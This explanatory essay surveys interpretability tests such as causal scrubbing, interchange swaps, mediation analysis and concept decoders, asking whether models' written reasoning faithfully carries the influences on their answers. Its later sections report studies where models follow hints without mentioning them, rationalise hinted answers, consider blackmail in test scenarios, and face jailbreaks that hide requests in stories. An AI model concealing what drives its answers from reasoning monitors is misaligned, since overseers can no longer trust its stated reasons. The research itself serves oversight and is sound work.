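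For 69 models added later, they changed the strict loss to include each unaligned node in the swap with a probability of 50%. They did this to stop the network from learning backup behaviour, in which the other unaligned nodes compensate for the one that was swapped. The old loss would never penalise the majority-vote network, but the new one could, because R1 and R2 would be swapped together a quarter of the time. The new loss would also penalise the cancelling network, because half of the swaps would include exactly one of its two cancelling nodes.

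### Causal scrubbing as a complement test

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, changes everything that would be irrelevant if an explanation were correct and checks that the output stays the same. *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods* (Erik Jenner, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev, 2023) explains how this differs from interchange interventions.

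Suppose someone claims that a bird classifier chooses a species only by whether the wings are red. To test this, an experimenter picks a base photograph of a red-winged bird and replaces its wing score with the score from another red-winged bird, chosen at random. The experimenter also replaces everything the explanation leaves out, such as activations that respond to the beak or the background, with values from a random photograph. None of these replacements changes whether the wings are red, so if the claim is true, the classifier should still choose the same species.

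This test replaces the rest of the system, as a complement test does, and replaces the channel's contents with others that have the same meaning. It can therefore detect leakage as well as a bypass. It also needs less from the explanation than an ordinary swap, because the experimenter only has to know which inputs share a value, not calculate what the output should become.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test when more information is irrelevant under the explanation, because it can replace only that information. Jenner and colleagues give the example of an "explanation" that includes every node of the network and treats all the information in each one as relevant. Causal scrubbing then has nothing to replace, so the explanation always passes, even though it is uninformative.

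Causal scrubbing can also miss failures because it compares the average output before and after the replacements rather than checking each input. In the one-bit network that outputs R1, with both inputs equally common, replacing R1 with its value on a random input makes half of the answers wrong but leaves the average output at 0.5. Researchers usually apply the method to the loss, which would expose this case because the average error rises from 0 to 0.5. But a rise in loss on some inputs can still cancel a fall on others.

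The network that outputs M + R1 − R2 still passes. Causal scrubbing takes all the irrelevant values that feed a given node from the same random input, so R1 and R2 still cancel. An experimenter would need to draw them from different inputs to see the problem.

Causal scrubbing is stricter than ordinary swaps in another respect. It copies each node once for every path from that node to the output, so that different paths can carry values from different inputs. For example, if two later parts of a network read the same activation, one can receive its value from one photograph and the other from a second. This creates mixtures that no ordinary swap can produce, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

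Jenner and colleagues leave open whether the strictest test is the best one. If a network has two identical copies of a circuit and averages their results, an explanation must mention both copies to pass causal scrubbing or interchange interventions. But the copies always agree on ordinary inputs, so an explanation that describes only one still predicts every output on those inputs. The omission may be harmless if the explanation is used only for predictions on similar inputs, but it matters to someone who plans to edit the channel, because editing only the copy described will have half the expected effect.

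### Parts that ordinary runs never move

All these swaps use values from real runs, so they cannot show what happens when a part takes a value that no run produces. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built a benchmark that includes this problem. They assembled ten systems with accepted high-level explanations, including a simulated gas, a compiled transformer and a computer processor, and made false versions of each explanation. They tested which of more than 30 measures could distinguish the true explanations from the false ones.

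Their own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), turns the equation for causal abstraction into a graded score:

CAE = E_i [D(Solve(H_ω(i)), τ(Solve(N_i)))].

D is the distance between what the explanation predicts and what the system does, and E_i averages over a chosen distribution of interventions. Some of these interventions overwrite the variables that the explanation leaves out (the unmapped variables) with random noise. The explanation predicts that this will have no effect, so any effect raises the error.

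Six small experiments tested particular mistakes. In one, the system computed m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2 separately from x, while in the false explanation y was computed from m, as y = 1.5m + 0.5. Both give the same y on every ordinary input. IIA detected this total bypass, as expected from the derivation.

IIA missed a different case. The explanation said that x determines m and m determines the output, but the system computed

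y = m OR (a XOR b),

where a and b were unmapped variables. XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. In ordinary runs this never happened, so the extra term stayed off, and swapping m always gave the predicted answer. Copying a or b from another ordinary run would not have helped either. CAE found the problem by setting them to random values, and a version of CAE without that step did not.

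In this example, the explanation's claim that a and b can't affect the output is false, even though neither variable is a bypass in normal use. They don't depend on x, so they carry no information about the input. An engineer who later connects either one to the input would create a bypass that the earlier swap tests gave no reason to expect.

Invented values can put the system into a state that never arises naturally. In an experiment about such states, adding noise to unmapped variables sometimes did this, which raised the error of the correct explanation too. The test still worked but needed more samples.

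Méloux and colleagues conclude that only causal measures reliably separate good explanations from bad ones, and only when they include the unmapped variables. Their experiments support the first claim more broadly than the second. Only two of the ten systems, a logic circuit and a model of gene regulation, had any unmapped variables. For the other eight, the two versions of CAE are the same test. The case for including unmapped variables therefore rests mainly on examples designed to require them. These examples show that leaving them out can matter, but not how often it does in trained networks.

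### Swaps close to the output

Even in a real language model, a swap can succeed so easily that we learn little from it about the rest of the mechanism. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) provides a clear case, though it is about training a model so that a given behaviour depends on fewer connections.

The method starts with all connections open. In each round, it ranks them by estimated importance and closes the least important. A closed connection carries the value from a matched prompt with a different correct answer, so testing the remaining circuit is also a kind of complement test. The method then trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's outputs through the connections still open. It undoes the round if task accuracy or general language ability falls too far.

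In one of the tasks, indirect object identification, a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to earlier research, "subject-inhibition" heads in GPT-2 small mark the repeated name, John, as the one to avoid, and "name-mover" heads then copy the other name to the output. Senthil Kumar swapped the values of each group of heads and counted how often the answer changed as that account predicts.

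| What the experimenter swapped | Condensed circuit | Circuit found without retraining | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover heads, next to the output | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Subject-inhibition heads, one step earlier | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Random heads, as a control for the earlier step | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The three systems score almost the same in the first row. The name-mover heads write almost directly to the output, so replacing their values largely determines the answer, regardless of the earlier computation. In the unmodified model, the same swap one step earlier fails about a third of the time. Other routes may still carry the original name, which would explain why the condensed circuit does better, since it closes most of them. But the heads at that earlier step may also hold only part of the variable, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the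 scores alone.

A communication bottleneck placed just before the output may score well because of its position. A high score there is evidence that the last step reads the channel, but only weak evidence about how the answer got into it.

The smaller circuits also let Senthil Kumar test how connections work together. He removed each pair of connections in 48 circuits and compared the joint effect with the sum of the two separate effects. In every circuit, the joint effect differed from the sum for at least one pair. In the largest circuit for completing Python documentation, removing any single connection never lowered accuracy by as much as five points. Yet across the circuits for that task, removing all the retained connections typically took accuracy from 100% to zero. Someone who tested such connections one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

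Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of connections grows. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, and one with 400 has 2⁴⁰⁰. There are usually far more than 400 parts outside a channel, so tests can only sample their combinations.

### How many swaps are enough

If an explanation fails on a fraction p of swaps, the chance that n random swaps all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, an experimenter needs about 3/p swaps, which is 300 for a failure rate of 1% and 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

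Méloux and colleagues confirmed the pattern with compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list. They tested a false explanation that fails only when the first number is the smallest, which happens in one out of ℓ lists when each list has ℓ numbers. The number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to ℓ. It depended on how rarely the explanation failed, and the complexity of the transformer made little difference.

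Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to report what a limited number of swaps has established. The experimenter first states which inputs and which interventions the claim is about. The quantity of interest, θ, is the average score over those two distributions, for instance the share of swaps that fail. After n random swaps with an observed average of θ̂, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

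|θ̂ − θ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

That margin is valid only if the experimenter fixed the number of swaps in advance. But people often look at the results as they come in and may stop when the score looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that hold simultaneously at every point in the experiment. The simplest confidence sequence widens the margin at 1,000 swaps to about 9.5 points. A more efficient one narrows the range when the results vary little, as when nearly all swaps succeed. For one simplified version of a digit classifier, the more efficient sequence took 64 swaps to establish a fidelity of at least 90%, while the simplest took 1,141.

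The same framework allows a deliberate search for failures. At each step, the program draws an intervention from

q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃,

where Π is the distribution that the claim is about and q̃ favours interventions that look likely to fail. It then multiplies each score by Π/q, so that the search does not make failures appear more common than they are. Suppose a bypass affects one swap in 10,000, but a researcher has a good guess about the trigger, and one in ten swaps from q̃ hits it. With α = 0.3, about 3% of all swaps will reveal the bypass, so 1,000 swaps are almost certain to find it. After weighting, the estimated failure rate will still be around one in 10,000.

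But this requires a good guess. In Asiaee's experiments, this kind of search was more useful for finding failures than for confirming that an explanation was faithful. For the digit classifier, it increased the number of swaps needed from 64 to 131.

A guarantee about θ is also only as informative as the score and interventions behind it. The network that outputs M + R1 − R2 would receive a perfect certificate for channel swaps, no matter how many swaps the experimenter ran. Asiaee also certified five circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with between 3 and 13 heads. Copying their activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one restored between 95.9% and 97.2% of the original behaviour, so all five passed a 90% threshold. The 3-head circuit consisted of name-mover heads, and its certificate does not mean the model's other heads are idle.

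The choice of interventions can change the verdict. The simplified digit classifier kept 256 of the original's 512 hidden units, and each swap replaced a random selection of the kept units. The two classifiers agreed 99.0% of the time when each kept unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. With few replacements, the kept and discarded units still come mostly from the same image, so any influence from the discarded units tends to support the expected answer. With many replacements, the two groups conflict, and that influence shows up as disagreement. Larger swaps also create more unusual mixtures of activations, so some of the extra disagreement may have little to do with how the classifier normally works.

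## When the channel is a model's written reasoning

When a language model reasons in writing before it answers, a practice called chain-of-thought, information can usually reach the answer without passing through that reasoning. The model can still use the question while answering, unless someone removes it, as in Markovian training, and its layers compute a good deal that it never writes down. Researchers therefore try to measure how much influence passes through the written reasoning and how much bypasses it.

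### Editing the steps while the question stays visible

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested 12 models on tasks where the intermediate text fully determines the right answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric true or false, then works out the score. In another, it traces a short Python function step by step, then gives the output. The researchers edited the rubric or the trace, left the original input in the prompt, and checked whether the model's new answer followed from the edited version.

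The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave a grade that agreed with its own rubric 83% of the time, and agreed both before and after the edit 70% of the time. For the Python functions, the same figures were 74% and 16%. A capable model can work out a function's output from the code itself, so a false trace has little effect on its answer. When the model passed the edited structure to a program that computed the final answer, most of the mismatch disappeared. The program has no access to the question, so it can't bypass the structure, but this explains only part of the improvement because the program also adds up rubrics without mistakes.

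This kind of edit makes the trace conflict with the question, so a model may be right to ignore the false trace. The result does not show how much the trace contributes when it agrees with the question. However, the small models that Cox and colleagues tested often followed misleading reasoning, even on tasks where they hadn't needed any reasoning.

Inserted text may also have little effect because it doesn't fit its surroundings. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model may decide to blackmail someone, and inserted sentences into its reasoning that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other runs had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. A weak response to a handwritten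 edit is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

### Direct and mediated effects

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a change in the input among the routes by which it can reach the output. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) gave the general definitions. Zaman and Srivastava apply them to hints, such as a statement, added to a multiple-choice question, that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.

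Let x be the question without the hint and x_h the question with it. Let c be the reasoning that the model writes for x, and c_h the reasoning it writes for x_h. Finally, let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model has question x and reasoning c in front of it. Averaged over many questions,

Total effect = p(x_h, c_h) − p(x, c)

Direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Mediated effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

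To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint to the question but keeps the reasoning that the model wrote without it. To measure the mediated effect, the experimenter leaves the hint out of the question but supplies the reasoning that the model wrote with it. Both measurements use the interchange interventions from earlier sections, here swapping the written reasoning.

Suppose a hint raises the probability that a model answers B from 0.20 to 0.80, a total effect of 0.60. If the question includes the hint but the reasoning comes from the run without it, the probability is 0.35, so the direct effect is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. If the reasoning comes from the hinted run but the question omits the hint, the probability is 0.65, so the mediated effect is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. The two effects add up to the total here, and three quarters of the hint's influence passes through the written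 reasoning.

This analysis is easier to do on language models than on people. To find the direct effect of a drug that gives patients headaches, a doctor would need to know how much aspirin each patient would have taken without it, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. An experimenter can run a model on both versions of a question repeatedly. The model may write different reasoning each time, though, so a single pair of texts gives only a rough estimate.

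### When the effects do not add up

The two effects may not add up to the total effect if the hint and the reasoning interact. The table repeats the worked case and adds two others with the same total effect.

| Question | Reasoning | Worked case | Each needs the other | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Unhinted | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hint | Unhinted | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| No hint | Hinted | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
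| Hint | Hinted | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Direct effect** | | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| **Mediated effect** | | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| **Sum of the two** | | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.10 |

The middle case could arise if the hinted reasoning concludes that "the professor's choice fits best". That conclusion doesn't identify an option unless the prompt includes the hint, and the hint has little effect on the model's answer without the reasoning. In the last case, either the hint or the reasoning is enough to sway the answer, so including both has almost no additional effect.

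Pearl describes an extreme version of the middle case. A treatment cures a patient only if the patient also takes aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only when treated. The treatment has no direct effect, because that effect is measured with aspirin held at its untreated level of zero, where the treatment doesn't work. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the treatment also has no mediated effect, even though it cures the patient.

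A different definition of the indirect effect makes the parts always sum to the total. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes how Robins and Greenland paired the direct effect with this "total indirect effect" in 1992. For a hint, the total indirect effect is p(x_h, c_h) − p(x_h, c), which measures what the hinted reasoning adds when the hint is already present. In the middle case, it is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, or 92% of the total, whereas the mediated effect of 0.10 is only 17%. In the last case, the total indirect effect is 8% of the total and the mediated effect is 92%. A statement that reasoning carries some percentage of a hint's effect is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers also report the four probabilities.

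### Hints that work through the text without appearing in it

Zaman and Srivastava estimated both effects for reasoning that an automated judge had classified as not mentioning the hint. With the professor hint, the mediated effect, which goes through the text, was above zero for all three of their small models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the three sets for Llama-3-8B, but smaller on two of the three for Gemma-3-4B.

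Which effect was larger also depended on the kind of hint. The direct effect was usually larger when a metadata tag in the prompt gave the answer, while the mediated effect was usually larger when black squares marked an option, following a pattern in the example questions. The paper suggests that stating the answer outright encourages the model to justify it afterwards, while a subtle cue shapes the reasoning itself. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative mediated effect. The reasoning the model wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than the reasoning it wrote without the hint, so the text partly counteracted the hint.

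A positive mediated effect is good evidence that the answer depends on the text, but the effect could come from a very small part of the text. If the hint fixes a model's answer as B before the model writes a justification ending with "so the answer is B", copying that text into a prompt without the hint will still raise the probability of B.

Another weakness is that the judge detected only 31% of the texts that mentioned a hint, so some of the reasoning in the analysis may have mentioned it after all. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions, but this doesn't show whether the mediation results would also stay the same.

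Macar and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing the texts by hand and transplanting them a sentence at a time. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a professor's wrong suggestion and found 40 for which the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations from the model, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

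The share of runs that gave the suggested answer usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. This suggests that the last line is not the only part of the text that influences the answer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

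However, they selected texts that ended in the suggested answer. Reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might also push the model towards it sentence by sentence, so the gradual rise alone doesn't prove that the hint biased each sentence. Comparing them with such texts would help separate the two explanations. The change in how often "Wait" appears is more direct evidence that hints alter the reasoning.

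### Patching the activations of reasoning tokens

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, intervene on the activations that a model computes at the positions of the reasoning tokens, whereas swapping text treats the words as the channel. They run the model on a prompt with reasoning and on one without it. At one layer, they overwrite the activations at the reasoning positions with activations from the run without reasoning, then record how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. This fall, D_R, counts as zero if the answer becomes more likely.

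Overwriting activations can disrupt a model wherever it happens. As a control, the researchers patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning and average the result over several draws to get D_C. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) for the layer is

CMI = max(0, D_R − D_C) / max(D_R + D_C, 0.001),

or zero if D_R + D_C is below 0.0001. The bypass score is 1 − CMI. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.8 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the CMI is 0.6/1.0 = 0.6 and the bypass score is 0.4.

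They applied this to 11 models, most of them from the Phi and Qwen families, using 20 yes-or-no questions. Averaged over layers, the CMI ranged from 0.000 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE. Most models had a positive CMI in only some of their layers. Results also varied greatly between examples. On 20 school maths problems, scores for DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, ranged from 0 to 0.868, and five were exactly 0.

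These bypass scores do not estimate the direct effect in mediation analysis, because the experiment never changes the question while holding the reasoning fixed. If patching the reasoning and patching the control positions both lower the log-probability by 2, the bypass score is 1, although the reasoning positions clearly matter. The ratio also does not reflect the size of the effect. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.001 and patching the control positions does not lower it, the CMI is 1, even though a probability of 0.5 would fall only to about 0.4995.

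Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low CMI at one layer does not necessarily mean the model bypassed its written reasoning completely. Attention may have moved the relevant information to other positions at an earlier layer, in which case patching the original positions comes too late.

The prompts are a more basic problem. In the main experiments, the researchers supplied the reasoning instead of having the models write it. They used facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset for the yes-or-no questions, and worked solutions for the maths problems. In a further test on ten questions about common misconceptions, the prompt contained only the instruction to think step by step, followed by the answer. The CMI was close to zero almost everywhere in this test, and the paper interprets this as near-total bypass even though the prompts contained no reasoning for the model to bypass.

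The source of the replacement activations may also distort the scores. In the shorter prompt without reasoning, the answer comes straight after the question, where the longer prompt begins its reasoning. Copying activations between the same positions may therefore insert information about the answer, which would make D_R too small. Others could repeat the method on reasoning that models write themselves, but the study's numbers are weak evidence about how much current models rely on such reasoning.

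### Comparing reasoning with a direct answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ask whether a model uses the same internal features when it reasons first as when it answers immediately. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For each question, they run the model both ways and take the features active at the answer position in both runs.

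They then subtract the shared features from the activation in the direct run and measure

Δp = P(answer | original activation) − P(answer | activation without the shared features).

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, Δp is 0.6. Across four sets of questions and five models with up to 9 billion parameters, removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of random features active in only one of the runs had almost none. The shared features were nearly as important as the same number of the strongest features in the direct run, and they mattered in the run with reasoning too.

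The amount of overlap poorly predicted its importance. Among examples where the two runs were more similar than the median, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This matches the earlier distinction between information that a probe can find and information that a network uses.

One would expect a large Δp even if the reasoning were unnecessary, but Wang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of faithful reasoning. They include only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. The model could work out these answers directly from the question in both runs, using the same features each time and none of its written reasoning. Because they never edit the reasoning, their test can't distinguish this case from one where the answer depends on it.

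The method is more useful for finding content that the text leaves out. In several cases, features that mattered to the answer had no counterpart in the text. For a question about Chinese folk art, the shared features in Gemma-2-9B included one associated with Chinese-to-English translation, although translation appears nowhere in the written reasoning. But not every omission matters equally, since a reader probably doesn't need to know about a translation feature to assess an argument about folk art.

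### How often current models mention a hint

These tests go back to two studies from 2023, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises. Turpin and colleagues showed that biasing features in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied widely between tasks.

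Later work measured how often models acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. Young reports earlier figures of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, then tests 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Their acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate depended strongly on which text counted as the explanation. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answers shown to users.

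In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used difficult science questions that each model could usually answer correctly and added a hint to the prompt pointing to a wrong answer. A simple hint gave the letter of that answer, while a complex hint gave a rule for finding it, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, so the hinted answer is C.

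Their main measure is the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, minus the share on which it chose the hinted option when given no hint. For simple hints, this ranged from 0.03 for two open-weight models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models. GPT-5.5 dropped to 0.05, and the highest figure was 0.17, for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but nearly always showed the calculation.

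The pattern supports the 2025 argument by Emmons and colleagues that if a model can't work something out within its layers, it has to do so in writing, where people can see it. In mediation terms, the direct route is open but can't carry an influence that requires more computation than the layers can perform. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from another, that the models could decode the complex hints silently but were less likely to follow hints that were harder to decode.

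Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much written reasoning helped each model decode a hint. Some models could decode certain complex hints almost as well without it, yet they usually still wrote out the calculation. The rate at which models followed a hint without acknowledging it did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and type of complex hint. This is reassuring about current models, but further training could change it, since nothing forces a model to write out a calculation it can do without writing.

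### Whether an unmentioned influence makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that leaves out a hint is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affects a computation spread across many layers. A test that checks only whether the text mentions the hint can reject an otherwise accurate text and accept one that mentions a hint the model didn't use.

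As evidence of incompleteness, they sampled many responses to the same question. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the hint was close to 90%. But the chance would be about the same if each text independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning it (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%). The model could evidently mention the hint, but a person who read one text would usually not learn of it.

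In the worked case, the hint raised the probability of B from 0.20 to 0.80. Suppose the reasoning argues for B on its merits and leaves out the hint, so a reader would expect the model to choose B without it. That expectation is roughly correct if the experimenter deletes the hint but keeps the text, because the probability falls only to 0.65. If the experimenter deletes the hint and lets the model reason again, the probability falls to 0.20. The text therefore explains fairly well how the answer followed from the reasoning, but poorly why the model reasoned that way.

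Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the process that produced the output, and writing the reasoning is part of that process. By this definition, omitting a decisive hint makes an explanation less faithful even if the hint's whole effect on the output passes through the text. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the omission doesn't make the reasoning a mere afterthought. A large mediated effect refutes the claim that it is one, but not the claim that the explanation is less faithful.

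Omitting an influence is also different from giving a false reason. Dhoot and colleagues tested four training stages of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish intermediate versions. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that it conflicted with the hinted answer, and wrote that it would give the hinted answer anyway. After the next stage, it was less likely to follow the hint, but when it did, it tended to reinterpret the question until the hinted answer seemed to follow. Among answers that followed the hint, the share that concealed it rose from 43% to 57%. Both versions mention the hint in some texts and not in others, so counting mentions would miss much of this change.

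A mediated influence at least leaves something in the text to examine, but finding it can be hard. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. In a statistical model, the kinds of sentences that appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference between Black women and White men. A sentence calling a candidate overqualified can affect the decision without revealing that the name made the model more likely to write it. A reader would have to compare many texts about different candidates to notice the name's influence.

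A monitor may succeed without using the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a monitor a small set of responses to questions with hints from an authority, and it correctly identified which answers had changed. A rule that used only the final answers did just as well. The monitor's success is therefore no evidence that the reasoning exposed the hint's influence. A fair test would have to compare monitors with and without access to the reasoning.

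## When the channel belongs to a separate explainer

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer, but a separate explainer's description of that model does not. Editing the description therefore shows only what the explainer's answer depends on. Finding out what the explained model's behaviour depends on requires intervening on that model.

### A correct prediction for the wrong reason

Suppose a language model's activations contain two yes-or-no signals, one for danger to people and one for legal risk. Both are on for every harmful request and off for every harmless one. The model refuses whenever the danger signal is on, and the legal signal has no effect on its decision. An explainer has learned to read only the legal signal. When that signal is on, the explainer passes the concept "legal risk" through its channel and predicts a refusal on legal grounds.

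| Intervention on a harmful request | Explainer's prediction | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses because of legal risk | Refuses |
| Delete "legal risk" from the explainer's channel | Complies | Refuses |
| Turn off the legal signal in the model | Complies | Refuses |
| Turn off the danger signal in the model | Refuses because of legal risk | Complies |

Without intervention, the explainer predicts every refusal correctly. Deleting the concept changes its prediction, as it should if the explainer relies on its channel. The explainer's mistake about the model's reasons shows up only in the last two rows, where the experimenter changes the model itself. More training on predicting refusals wouldn't correct this mistake, because the two signals predict refusals equally well.

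### How a predictive concept decoder works

Huang and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, built their explainer for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It answers a question about Llama in four steps:

1. Llama reads a piece of text. At each token, an encoder takes the activation a from layer 15, which is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. The encoder measures how strongly a points in each of 32,768 learned directions, one per concept, and keeps the 16 strongest.
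3. It converts those 16 strengths into a new vector, a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b). W_enc holds the concept directions, b is a learned adjustment, TopK sets all but the 16 largest values to zero, and W_emb produces the new vector.
4. A decoder receives these vectors in place of words, followed by the question, and writes an answer. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of added weights, and it never sees a.

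The encoder doesn't get the question as input, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions. In the terms used for other bottlenecks, the encoder is the sender, the decoder is the receiver, and the concept list is the channel.

Pretraining uses web passages divided into three consecutive 16-token stretches. Llama processes the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder learns to predict the third as it appears in the passage, which may differ from what Llama would have written. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions, with slightly worse results. After 72 million tokens, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about how Llama represents a user, for example as married or unmarried.

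People read descriptions of the concepts, but the decoder receives vectors. A separate automated system writes each description from the passages in which the concept is most active. Some descriptions are hard to connect to an answer. In one example, the system message implied that the user was male, and the concepts that helped the decoder included two described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The exact strengths of the concepts may also leak information that is missing from the descriptions.

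### What gets through the concept list

Huang and colleagues tested the decoder on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. One jailbreak splits a forbidden request into three words and hides them in a storytelling game. The decoder received activations from the prompt and a question about what the assistant was thinking. An automated judge counted the jailbreak as detected only if the decoder named the whole harmful action.

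Removing the bottleneck at test time, so that the decoder received the full activations, more than tripled awareness on this jailbreak, even though the decoder had never trained on such input. Llama's activations evidently contained information about the harmful action that 16 concepts per token failed to convey. So if the explainer doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that the explained model doesn't represent it.

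The bottleneck did not always hurt performance. On a jailbreak that presents the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder with 16 concepts had an awareness rate of about 50%. The rate was below 30% both for questioning Llama directly and for using an explainer trained without a bottleneck.

A second experiment used 50 harmful requests that Llama refused, usually citing the user's safety. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of the 50 requests, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal or formal contexts and circumstances of responsibility. The researchers treat this as independent support for the decoder's answer, because the system that wrote the descriptions had no access to what the decoder said.

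The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems from the figure of 48 out of 50. The concept was active almost every time, but the decoder mentioned liability only about half the time, so the concept's presence can't explain when the decoder gave that answer. The concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events. It would help to know how often the concept is active for harmless requests, because if it is active for nearly any formal request, its presence tells us little about refusals.

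### Removing a concept and asking the same question

The 2025 paper reports no test that removes or swaps individual concepts and then repeats the question. Such a test would be easy to run on the refusals. After the encoder chooses its 16 concepts for each token, an experimenter would delete the liability concept wherever it appears and ask the decoder the same question again. Deleting it before the selection would let another concept take its place, changing two things at once.

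The test needs a control for guessing. The decoder is a language model that has background knowledge of how companies and their products behave, so a question about whether an assistant is worried about "itself" may lead it to mention liability without using the list. An experimenter can measure this by asking the same question with concept lists from unrelated prompts. A second control deletes a random concept of similar strength, to check whether any deletion changes the decoder's answer. The table gives invented results for two explainers that look the same in ordinary use.

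| What the decoder receives | Answers mentioning liability, explainer A | Answers mentioning liability, explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Full list from a refused request | 50% | 50% |
| List from an unrelated prompt | 46% | 5% |
| Full list without the liability concept | 49% | 12% |
| Full list without a random concept | 50% | 49% |

Explainer A gets most of its answer from the question, while Explainer B gets its answer from the list. The liability concept accounts for about 37 points, the difference between the last two rows. This reliance on the list would be evidence of positive listening by the decoder. If deleting the concept had no effect, the experimenter would still need to check whether related concepts carried the same information.

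A separate explainer may guess instead of reading the activations. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites evidence that a reader of the conversation can pass existing tests without any activations, and that explainers often report their own knowledge rather than the explained model's. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a useful check for an explainer that ranks candidate concepts by how well they match an activation. The check keeps the candidates fixed, swaps in a different activation, and tests whether the ranking changes.

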